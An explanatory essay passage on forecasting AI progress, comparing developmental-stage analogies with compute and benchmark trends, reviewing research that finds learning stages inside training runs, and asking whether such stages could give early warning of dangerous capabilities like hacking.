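Computation and algorithms had each been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute grew by about one. If the next jump requires *G* orders of magnitude and growth continues at *r* per year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it is complete at

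*T* = 2023.2 + *G*/*r*.

With *r* = 1, a jump of 4.5 orders of magnitude ends in autumn 2027, and a jump of 6 ends in early 2029. Both jump sizes come from Aschenbrenner's range for the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so 2027 is at the early end of what his trend rates imply. He allowed for computation to grow faster than the trend, which would make the date earlier.

This formula does not use the ages, so someone who called the three models A, B and C, or replaced the elementary school pupil with Murati's toddler, would get the same year. Extrapolating from the ages alone works much less well. A learner who went from four to 17 in four years would be 30 after another four, but most 30-year-olds are not AI researchers, and people gain less between 17 and 30 than between four and 17. If companies halved the growth of their spending, the formula would give a later date, but a forecast based only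 on the ages would stay the same.

The school labels do contribute to the other half of the forecast, what the models of 2027 will be able to do. "A jump as large as the last one" has no unit, and the labels suggest an obvious next level. A critique in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the comparison between GPT-4 and a bright high schooler the first of Aschenbrenner's leaps of faith. A reader who thinks less of GPT-4 should expect less capable successors, but in the same year. Even here, Aschenbrenner used age as a smooth scale and did not argue that models must master one kind of thinking before they can acquire the next.

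### A jump from longer thinking

The same essay also forecasts a capability jump without reference to school age. In mid-2024, a model could reason coherently about a problem for only a few hundred tokens, which Aschenbrenner equated with a few minutes of human thought. He argued that a model able to use millions of tokens, the equivalent of several months' work, would be enormously more capable. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, might be enough to teach models to plan and correct their own mistakes.

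Aschenbrenner also estimated the size of the gain. Andy Jones had found in 2021, in experiments on the board game Hex, that 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play could replace one order of magnitude in training. If language models behaved similarly, four more orders of magnitude of computation while answering could replace about three in training. Aschenbrenner compared this very roughly to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

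In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Aschenbrenner had described the cause and rough size of this jump a few months earlier, though he did not name a test and said the gain would follow if researchers could unlock it. He based his reasoning on a board game and on the distinction psychologists draw between quick and deliberate thinking in adults.

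### A life story for ChatGPT

*Three scenarios of development*, subtitled "a predictive psychobiography of ChatGPT", is the forecast that draws most openly on developmental psychology. A psychobiography interprets one person's life using psychological theory. This one combines Piaget's stages and Vygotsky's account of social learning with two theories that extend into adulthood, Erik Erikson's sequence of personal conflicts and Daniel Levinson's eras of adult life. It follows ChatGPT from pre-adulthood to middle adulthood and proposes three possible outcomes: AGI, a "Golem" and a "Golemagi". In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that serves its maker and sometimes gets out of control.

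The paper's published summary gives no date, test or probability for any of the three. Checking the forecast would require definitions of which systems count as a Golem or a Golemagi, and some result that fits neither these nor AGI. The summary also states that AI has no intentions or self-concept. Erikson and Levinson described how people form an identity and build a life around it, so it is unclear what would move a system without a self-concept from one of their stages to the next. The paper's advice that people should guide and regulate AI would be just as reasonable if ChatGPT had no stages.

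*AGI imagined* describes another sequence, in which people give a "social AGI" more autonomy as they perceive less risk. The stages may differ greatly in length, and the last could take much longer than the first. The sequence has no dates, and its order depends partly on what society permits rather than on what the machine can do.

*Neurodevelopment as blueprint* (2026) makes the stronger claim that AGI may have to pass the main milestones of human brain development in sequence. It presents this as a hypothesis that experiments could refute and nobody has yet confirmed. Like Piaget's, this is a claim about preconditions, so an AGI that skipped the milestones would count against it. GPT-4o reasons well about mechanics but has a poor grasp of hidden objects, which already seems to conflict with the hypothesis, but a defender can reply that GPT-4o is not an AGI. To make the hypothesis testable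 before AGI exists, its supporters would have to name an intermediate ability that no system can reach without object permanence.

### How fast models improved

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These are some of the models that held the highest score when they came out:

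| Release | Model | ECI | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 3 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 29 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 23 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 11 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 15 |

The best score rose by almost 13 points in the second half of 2024, after rising by less than 4 in the previous fifteen months. After this capability jump, the score grew steadily at a faster rate than before. Epoch AI estimates the later trend at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models.

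Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early scores on four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted the scores of the following six months. On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a gap between them. Some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data do not rule out a gradual speed-up.

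It is less clear when the change began. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* dates the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the acceleration in another measure to February or March 2024. If these dates are right, the faster trend began months before the first reasoning model, and several models without built-in reasoning already followed it.

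The choice of curve may partly explain this puzzle. A line that can bend but not jump has to steepen early to reach the higher scores in time. In September 2024, o1-mini was about 4 points ahead of the best ordinary model. If the two trends rise by 6 and 14 points a year, they cross 4/(14 − 6) = 0.5 years earlier, in March 2024. A sudden jump in September would then look like a bend in March. This does not explain why there are ordinary models on the faster trend.

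The ECI also shows how much the appearance of stages can depend on release dates. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead then changed hands 17 times, in smaller steps and at shorter intervals. Progress looks stepped when one company releases a much better model and the others need a year to catch up, and smoother when several companies release improved models every few weeks.

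METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a different measure. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to half. METR originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a milder change, a 40% acceleration in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. On a logarithmic scale, each trend would appear as a straight line with one bend.

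Scores on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, rose less evenly. The scores below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* and, for 2026, from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The last column makes it easier to compare scores near 0% and 100%, where percentages have little room to change.

| Date | Best score | Right answers for each wrong one |
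|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI's o3 | 2% | 0.02 |
| December 2024, with o3 | 24% | 0.32 |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | 0.69 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 15.7 |

The ratio in the last column grew about fifteenfold with a single model, only about doubled during 2025, and then grew more than twentyfold in nine months. A forecaster who extrapolated the 2025 trend would have missed most of the rise in 2026.

### How other forecasters did

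Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compared predictions from several groups with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who took what these leaders expected within six months and predicted it would take six to 18 months would have done well.

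Todd included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it passed that mark within months. He forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, for the same date, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. He attributes these errors partly to the acceleration of 2024. He did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also thought too little about the shape of the curve. When scores double at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%.

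The biggest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

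One of the most accurate forecasts was *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario. Revenue grew faster than *AI 2027* predicted, with Anthropic earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with the $38 billion predicted for the largest AI company.

These forecasters disagreed about how much weight to give recent trends, and those who expected the faster trend to continue or accelerate came closest. A theory of child development would not have helped them choose between the trends.

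### Which forecasts could fail

The table shows which of the five conditions each forecast in this section meets. The last column shows whether the forecast would change if its author stopped believing in developmental stages.

| Forecast | Stated in advance | Ability and test | Order, date or scale | Could prove wrong | Better than trend | Needs stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: AI researcher by 2027 | Yes | Ability, no exact test | Date | Yes, after 2027 | It is a trend | No |
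| Aschenbrenner: jump from longer thinking | Yes | No exact test | Rough size | In part | In direction | No |
| Murati: PhD level for specific tasks | Yes | No tasks named | Date | Hardly | No comparison | No |
| *Three scenarios of development* | Yes | No | None in its summary | Hardly | No comparison | Yes |
| *Neurodevelopment as blueprint* | Yes, for AGI | In part | Order | Yes | No result yet | Yes |
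| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Yes | Yes | Date | Yes, and it did | No | No |

Murati's forecast shows how much depends on the second condition. By the end of 2025, the best AI could solve about two in five FrontierMath problems, which would support her forecast if she meant mathematics. On the visual puzzles of BabyVision, the best model was still far behind ordinary adults. Because she had said only "specific tasks", her forecast would be correct if a model did as well as someone with a doctorate on even one task.

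Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027 is easier to judge because he defined the goal as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The school labels cannot be part of the test. GPT-2 has no reliable ECI score, and Epoch AI warns that even its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the ECI cannot show whether the models of 2027 will have made another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

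### One ladder or several

A school age and the ECI each reduce a model to a single number, which can hide differences between tasks. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's study of acceleration was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems on which a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Scores rose along a straight line, with no sign of a change in slope when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before then, so its analysis could have missed a small change.

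The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers had set out to improve models in both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check answers automatically. Those two facts explain why some abilities jumped and others did not, so there is no need to suppose a natural order of development.

An ability profile avoids the problem by scoring each skill separately, though it can still have stages. *Bridging Cognitive Architecture and Developmental Measurement for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes testing a system's general abilities first, then how it learns skills in particular fields, and finally how it performs in realistic settings. These stages are the order in which examiners give the tests, and a model might fail a general test but still do well in a realistic setting.

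Forecasters can also predict a profile one skill at a time. A survey about 2025 asked for separate predictions on several tests, and Epoch AI compared the median answers with the results:

| Test | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security problems) | 62% | 82% |

The respondents were almost exactly right about mathematics, although Todd's later forecast for the same test was far too low. They underestimated computer use by about 13 points and security by 20. If they had predicted only that models would reach university level by the end of the year, nobody could have told which of these abilities they had misjudged.

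## 2024 to 2026: finding stages inside training runs

Since 2024, some researchers have looked for stages within a single training run by comparing its checkpoints, rather than assigning school ages to finished models based on their behavior. This work is called developmental interpretability. In the older approach, mechanistic interpretability, researchers take a finished network apart to find out how it computes its answers, as Nanda and colleagues did with modular addition. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* compares the older approach to anatomy and the newer one to embryology.

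Researchers in developmental interpretability take the word "development" from biology, and none of them assume Piaget's stages. They cite the biologist Conrad Waddington, who pictured a growing cell as a ball rolling down through branching valleys, and the mathematician René Thom, who founded catastrophe theory. Van der Maas and Molenaar had already applied Thom's theory to child development, so the two fields share some mathematics. But developmental interpretability has no list of stages that every network must go through, so researchers have to find each network's stages by measurement.

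### When a more complex solution wins

Much of this research relies on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models such as neural networks. The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner that gives every possible set of weights a probability and revises the probabilities as it sees more examples. In simpler statistical models, the probability gradually narrows around one answer, but in a neural network many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, and most of the probability can move from one region of weights to another.

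A region's share of the probability is proportional to e^(−*F*), where *F* is its free energy, approximately

*F* = *nL* + *λ* log *n*.

*n* is the number of examples, *L* is the loss of the best weights in the region, *λ* is their complexity, and log is the natural logarithm. The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. The first term penalises poor fit and grows in proportion to *n*, while the second penalises complexity and grows much more slowly. The learner can therefore favour a simple, rough solution when *n* is small and switch to a more complex, more accurate one as *n* grows.

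Suppose a simple solution has *L* = 0.50 and *λ* = 10, and a complex one has *L* = 0.49 and *λ* = 40:

| Examples | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complex | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 766 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,268 | Simple |
| 31,000 | 15,603 | 15,604 | About equal |
| 100,000 | 50,115 | 49,461 | Complex |

The complex solution overtakes the simpler one when *n*/log *n* equals the difference in complexity divided by the difference in loss, which is 30/0.01 = 3,000. This happens at about 31,000 examples. If the complex solution's advantage in loss were half as large, it would take about 67,000.

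The change is abrupt because the probabilities depend exponentially on the free energy. At 30,000 examples the simple solution is more than 10,000 times as probable as the complex one, and at 32,000 the complex one is more than 6,000 times as probable as the simple one. As in the cusp model, two stable states exist under the same conditions, but this learner would show no hysteresis, because its probabilities depend only on the examples, not on which solution was more probable before.

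### Estimating the local learning coefficient

The complexity *λ*, called the local learning coefficient, describes how fast the range of good weights shrinks as we demand a lower loss. Suppose a network has a single weight *w*, whose best value is zero. If the loss rises as *w*², the weights that add at most *ε* to the loss span a range of 2*ε*^(1/2). If it rises as *w*⁴, they span 2*ε*^(1/4). Tightening *ε* from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first range from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2. The coefficient is the exponent of *ε*, which is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to *λ*, so in a larger network *λ* is roughly half the number of weights the network effectively uses.

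Researchers can't measure this range directly in a network with millions of weights, so they estimate *λ* with a random walk:

1. They start from a checkpoint and record its loss.
2. They change the weights in many small steps. Each step combines a push towards lower loss, some random noise and a pull back towards the checkpoint.
3. They average the loss along the walk, subtract the checkpoint's loss and multiply the difference by a constant.

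If the walk easily reaches other weights that work nearly as well, the average loss rises only a little and the estimate is low. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 20 walks of 200 steps at each checkpoint of a small language model. They multiplied the average rise in loss by a constant of 100/log 100, or about 21.7, so a rise of 2 would give an estimate of about 43.

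*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced the method and checked it on deep linear networks, where mathematicians can calculate the true value. For other networks the evidence is less direct. The theory defines the coefficient only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates when the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough, but they could not explain why. The method also needs a lot of computation. Estimating the coefficient across one run of their language model, which has only about 3 million weights, took around 200 hours on a graphics processor.

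### Stages in two small transformers

The language model had two layers of attention heads and no other layers. Hoogland and colleagues plotted its local learning coefficient over training, smoothed the curve and looked for points where it was level. They treated these points as boundaries between stages, then looked for what had changed in each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
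| 1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow each token |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use their positions |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some heads began to attend to the previous token |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and earlier text began to improve predictions |
| 5 | After 17,000 | No important change found |

The loss curve did not clearly show these boundaries. Some of the changes that prepared the model for stages 3 and 4 also started before those stages did. During stage 2, the heads that would later form the induction mechanism started to connect with one another, although neither their attention nor the model's answers had measurably changed.

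The order resembles the one Olsson and colleagues had found across finished models of increasing depth. Models without attention layers learned only which token follows which, and models with one attention layer also learned patterns with gaps. In this case, more training and a larger model gave similar sequences.

The second network had about 50,000 weights and learned to infer a hidden linear rule from noisy examples. Each example paired an input with an output, and the network had to predict the output for a new input. In the first 1,000 steps it learned to answer zero whatever the examples were, which is the best guess without using them. By step 40,000 it had learned to use the examples. Over the next two stages, until step 320,000, it kept improving on typical problems but got worse at problems with unusually large numbers. Many weights in its last layers shrank to zero, and its local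 learning coefficient fell.

The coefficient also fell in stage 3 of the language model's training. The theory doesn't easily explain this, because in the standard transition a network fits the data better but becomes more complex. Hoogland and colleagues write that no current theory fully explains stages in which a network becomes simpler.

These stages also differ from Piaget's, in which a child spends years before moving on to the next. In Hoogland and colleagues' networks, a stage is a period of change between two brief pauses. Where the pauses fall depends on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, how level the curve must be to count as a pause, and the scale of the time axis. Hoogland and colleagues used the logarithm of the step number, so the 8,500 steps of stage 4 take up as much room as steps 450 to 900.

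### From the ideal learner to ordinary training

Ordinary training follows a single path through the possible sets of weights rather than comparing them all, and a network can stay near a poor solution long after a better one has a lower free energy. Zhongtian Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that very small networks made rapid transitions under both ordinary training and ideal learning. They proposed that whenever ordinary training moves suddenly from one plateau to another, the ideal learner makes a corresponding move, but nobody has proved this for networks in general.

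An engineer therefore cannot use the figure of 31,000 examples to predict the training step at which a real network will change. Even for the ideal learner, a forecaster would need to know the loss and complexity of the second solution before any network had reached it. In practice, researchers measure both at checkpoints from a completed run.

The theory can still yield predictions about what a transition should look like. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, derived one about the influence of training examples, meaning how much the loss on one example changes if another counts for more in training. Suppose the ideal learner gives the old solution a probability *π* and the new one 1 − *π*. Part of the influence between examples *i* and *j* is then proportional to

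*π*(1 − *π*) × *dᵢ* × *dⱼ*,

where *dᵢ* and *dⱼ* are the differences in loss between the two solutions on those examples. The factor *π*(1 − *π*) is 0.25 when the solutions are equally probable but only 0.0475 when one has 95% of the probability. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of a transition, especially between examples on which the solutions disagree most. It may also change sign.

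Lee and colleagues first tested this on the deep linear network that Saxe and colleagues had used to study categories. The network learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Training on a dog helped it learn about a sparrow while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but hindered it once it was learning to separate mammals from birds. The team also retrained the network, leaving an example out for only a short period each time. Leaving it out changed the loss most at the time of peak influence.

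In the Pythia language models, the influence between tokens in repeated sequences began to change at about step 128, grew for about 30,000 steps and then declined. Other researchers had found that the induction mechanism in these models strengthens and weakens on a similar schedule. But the growth lasted about a fifth of the whole run, much longer than the sharp peak the theory suggests. A further experiment gave clearer evidence that timing matters. Giving repeated sequences more weight sped up the formation of induction heads far more when they were starting to form than earlier.

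### Learning a hidden structure

Two other studies used artificial tasks whose structure the researchers knew completely. *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe, 2025) used a puzzle about stones and potions. Eight stones sit at the corners of an imaginary cube, and each potion turns a stone into the one at the other end of an edge. A transformer with about 2 million weights read a list of such moves and had to predict what a potion would do to a given stone. Saha and colleagues left out every move made by one pair of opposite potions, which split the cube into two unconnected halves, and then tested the transformer on those potions.

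The right answer was always in the half without the given stone. Accuracy is therefore the chance of naming one of the puzzle's eight stones, times the chance that the named stone is in the right half, times the chance that it is the right stone if the half is right.

| Epochs, roughly | What the network learned | Accuracy if it guesses the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 20–100 | The answer is one of the puzzle's eight stones, out of 108 possible stones | 1 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 12.5% |
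| 100–240 | Which stone is right, if the half is right | 1 × 1/2 × 1 = 50% |
| 220–320 | Which half is right | 100% |

Saha and colleagues describe this as learning from coarse to fine, although the network identified the stone within a half before it could identify the half. This happened because the network used each stone's reward number as a shortcut. Neighbouring stones can have only certain numbers, which helped it narrow down the answer. When the researchers hid the number of the stone in the question, the last two steps changed places.

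Brainerd's objection to measurement sequences would apply to part of this order, because the correct stone is always in the correct half, so a network can't find the stone without finding the half. Saha and colleagues scored the stone only on answers in the correct half, which let them observe an order that the definitions don't determine. That order changed when they hid the number.

To find out what the later stages depend on, they froze one layer at a time, holding its weights fixed while the other layers kept training. Freezing any of the four transformer layers soon after the first stage greatly delayed the later stages and sometimes prevented them. After a certain point, freezing a layer made no difference. The later stages therefore depend on these layers continuing to train for a while, but this does not show that they depend on the first stage. Testing that would have required blocking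 the first stage itself, as Chen and colleagues did with BERT's grammatical attention.

Saha and colleagues trained a model on each version of the puzzle 54 times, with three random seeds and different training settings. Many of the runs never finished. Their main results use only the run that finished earliest for each seed.

| Version of the puzzle | Reached stage 1 | Reached stage 2 | Reached stage 3 |
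|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the missing potions | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Combine four known moves | 100% | 98% | 70% |
| Work out single moves from sequences of two | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out single moves from sequences of five | 100% | 37% | 13% |

In the last version, some of the failed runs also reached the third stage before the second. Someone who knew the usual order could have predicted which stage would probably come first, but not whether the others would follow.

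### Calculating the loss at each stage

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) used an invented grammar. Hidden symbols branch into two or three symbols at each of three levels, and the last level forms a sentence of 8 to 27 tokens. The transformer had to predict the last token. Because Parley drew the rules at random in known proportions, it was possible to calculate how well a network could do with a given amount of grammatical knowledge.

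At first, a network can only use the two tokens before the gap. In Parley's grammar, an average of two tokens would complete a group of three, and another two, with some overlap, would complete a pair. A network that can't tell which kind of group it is looking at has a loss of about

log 2 + ¾ log 2 = 1.21.

The test sentences contained only groups of three. Once the network can recognise such sentences, its loss falls to log 2, or 0.69, which is like raising the probability of the right token from 0.30 to 0.50. Using the second and third levels of rules lowers the loss further. The measured loss fell in steps and levelled off close to the calculated values.

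Parley also looked inside the networks for the cause of each step. A simple classifier trained to read hidden symbols from the network's internal activity could read one more symbol at each new step. This comes close to what Brainerd had asked of stage theories, because the cause is defined by the grammar and can be measured separately from the network's answers.

The calculation does not give the timing. Parley chose checkpoints at about 1,000, 16,000, 262,000 and 2.1 million training steps to represent the four stages. Networks with 6 and 12 layers had almost identical learning curves. Networks with 3 layers never reached the last stage, even after about ten million steps, so Parley suspects that reaching it takes at least 4 layers.

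### The "aha moment"

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a well-known report of a sudden change during reinforcement learning. It had trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its language model DeepSeek-V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains that the rewards depended only on the accuracy and format of the answers. As training went on, the answers became longer and better, and DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in which the model began to reconsider what it had written. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often marked the places where it reconsidered.

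R1-Zero's apparently new ability to reconsider its answers may have predated its reinforcement learning. When *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model before that training, on 500 mathematics problems, some of the answers already contained "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero reconsidered more often, but the answers in which it did so were not necessarily more accurate.

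Attempts to repeat the effect gave mixed results. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) lists four projects that used images as well as text, two with an aha moment and two without, although one of each kind started from the same model. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication in which the model learned to correct itself in complex ways, but its output never mentioned the corrections. Counting words like "wait" can therefore miss self-correction, and can also pick up those words where self-correction is of no use.

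In *SRPO* (2025), the frequency of self-correction rose gradually during training, but a gradual rise can look sudden. Suppose a hypothetical model corrects itself in 1% of its answers, and each round of training doubles the odds. The share would be about 7% after three rounds, 56% after seven, and 91% after ten. Someone who read a few answers from each round would probably notice nothing at first, then see self-correction in most answers. Doubling the odds would have no effect if the starting share were zero, so the outcome depends heavily on how often the base model already corrects itself.

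*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces the word "wait" to training before reinforcement learning. It also cites contrary evidence, including a report that self-checking emerged during reinforcement learning in a model with about a trillion weights. That report gave no figures for how often the base model had already used words like "wait". DeepSeek did not announce a date or threshold for the aha moment in advance, so even if it was a real transition, nobody had predicted it.

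### A mouse, some cheese and three phases

A much simpler task provides better evidence of distinct phases. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning by replacing loss with regret, the difference between the best possible average reward and the reward the learner actually gets. They predicted that a network would stay on plateaus of nearly constant regret, with sudden drops between them, and that the local learning coefficient would rise at each drop.

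They tested this with a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The mouse got a larger reward for arriving sooner. In one example, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The network went through three phases:

1. The mouse moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top-left area by a definite route, passing through the cheese if it could.
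3. It went straight to the cheese.

The grid has only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret exactly. As predicted, between phases the regret quickly fell and the coefficient quickly rose. But during the third phase the coefficient slowly fell again in every run, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, so a lower coefficient does not necessarily mean that a network has gone back to an earlier phase.

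### Do the stages recur?

The early stages recur fairly reliably when the same set-up is trained with different random seeds. Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model and a second network with five seeds each. The language model's first four stages appeared every time, as did all five stages of the second network. The language models differed more late in training, and the last stage split further in three of the five. Elliott and colleagues used 25 seeds and found a similar coefficient in the first phase each time, 28.4 on average, give or take 5.7.

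There is much less evidence across model sizes. Apart from the Pythia models, the language networks in these experiments either had at most a few million weights or learned invented languages, whereas commercial models have many billions of weights. Parley's 6-layer and 12-layer networks gave closely matching results, but both learned the same grammar. The best-supported stage is the formation of induction heads, which Aoyama and colleagues found in models with 50 million to 7 billion weights. Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that their other stages are universal, and they expect different designs, data or settings to produce different stages.

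The studies are also less independent than they may appear. Hoogland, Elliott and several of their co-authors work at Timaeus, a research organisation, and Hoogland also led the work on influence. Parley and Saha's team found stages without using the local learning coefficient, so the stages are less likely to be a product of that one measure.

### What the researchers predicted

Hoogland and colleagues found the stage boundaries first and then searched for changes that matched, so they did not predict the stages. Several of the tests they used were designed for known structures, such as induction heads. Their method can reveal a change before anyone knows what to look for, although somebody still has to work out what changed. Nanda and colleagues' progress measures, by contrast, required a finished network that they already understood.

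Lee's and Elliott's teams derived predictions from theory before describing their tests. Researchers had already seen plateaus and sudden drops in reinforcement learning, as Elliott and colleagues point out, so the predicted rise in the coefficient was more informative. Both teams predicted the form of a transition, but not which ability would come next in a model that nobody had yet trained.

Child psychology played almost no part in this work. Lee and colleagues cite Inhelder and Piaget among those who studied how knowledge reorganises. But they took their predictions from statistics, and their sequence of categories from the structure of the training data.

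Parley's calculation is the closest to a forecast of stages, because it derives the order of the stages and the loss at each one from the grammar alone. Pascual-Leone had hoped to do something similar for children by counting the items a task requires them to coordinate. A forecaster would need an equally complete description of a commercial language model's training text to do the same for that model. The forecaster would also need a way to calculate when each stage begins, which Parley leaves to future work even for the invented grammar.

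## 2025 to 2026: could stages warn of dangerous capabilities?

A warning can be much vaguer than Parley's calculation and still be useful. If a company learns a few months ahead that its next model may be able to break into computer networks, it can tighten its own security, build filters against misuse and delay the release, even without knowing the exact score the model will get.

A warning is of little use if it shows that a network is about to change but not whether it will get better at grammar or at hacking. It also has to come early enough for people to act. And the method has to work for models larger than any that exist, since nobody knows what those models will be able to do.

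False alarms matter too, because dangerous jumps are presumably rare. Suppose two out of 100 stretches of training contain a dangerous jump. A detector that catches 90% of the jumps but also goes off in 10% of the other stretches will give about two correct alarms and ten false ones. Some false alarms are worth accepting. When Biderman and colleagues tried in 2023 to forecast which training passages a language model would memorise, they gave priority to avoiding misses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that a miss meant training a full model that leaks the passage, whereas a false alarm wasted only a cheap trial run. Halting a full-size run over a false alarm would cost far more.

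| Method | What researchers have shown | What a forecaster must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental order | Some commercial multimodal models partly reversed children's order | An order that machines follow, and the dangerous ability's place in it |
| Progress measures | Hidden changes came before visible ones in small networks and BERT | The mechanism behind the ability |
| Catastrophe flags that precede a jump | Theory offers a warning for one class of transition in training | Which quantity to track, and what the change will bring |
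| Fine-tuning smaller models | Models with 3 billion weights gave good forecasts for models with 7 and 13 billion | A test of the ability, and the next model's loss |
| Trend extrapolation | Commercial models improved at hacking, as expected, but faster than the trend | Earlier scores above chance, and whether the rate will last |

### Forecasts from an order or from smaller models

The order in which children develop abilities would have misled a developer about GPT-4o, which did well on mechanical reasoning but badly on tasks involving hidden objects. The order in which language models learn is a better starting point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a fairly consistent order in which models pick up grammar early and quickly, accumulate facts and common sense slowly, and remain weak at reasoning throughout pretraining, the initial training on text. But the order depends on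 the data. Chang and Bergen found in 2022 that a word's frequency in the training text is the main predictor of when a language model learns it. In children, the word's length and how concrete its meaning is also matter.

An order of such broad skills also leaves out the abilities that developers worry about. Breaking into a company's network takes programming, planning, persistence and knowledge of particular software. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, regards hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A developer who sees those improvements should expect better hacking, because hacking depends on them, but can't tell from this when it will come.

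Fine-tuning smaller models could help developers estimate roughly when a dangerous capability will appear. To apply Snell and colleagues' method to hacking, a developer would fine-tune small models on growing numbers of hacking examples and record when their scores began to rise. Snell and colleagues' forecasts extended to models trained with 1.9 to 4.3 times as much computation as their best model. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that is about three to eight months of progress, which might be enough notice. But none of their tests resembled an attack on a network, which can take many hours of connected steps. The developer would also have to collect material that teaches AI models to hack.

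Another kind of forecast concerns rare behaviour in an existing model. Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely a model was to give a harmful response to each query in a small sample. The highest probability rose predictably with the number of queries, so they could extrapolate to as many as a thousand times more queries. A developer who has tested 10,000 queries could therefore estimate the worst case among 10 million. This helps the developer decide whether to release that model, but it doesn't help predict what a larger model will be able to do.

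### Early-warning signals in training

A progress measure requires a known mechanism, and nobody knows the mechanism of an ability that no model yet has. A developer could study the mechanism in one model and look for early signs of it in the next, but the measure may not work there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that a classifier trained to read a network's internal activity, like the one Parley used, becomes less accurate even at another checkpoint of the same model. The components that carry out an algorithm can also change while the algorithm stays the same. Nearly all the evidence for internal warnings is retrospective, according to the same review, and nobody had yet used the local learning coefficient to predict a transition before it happened.

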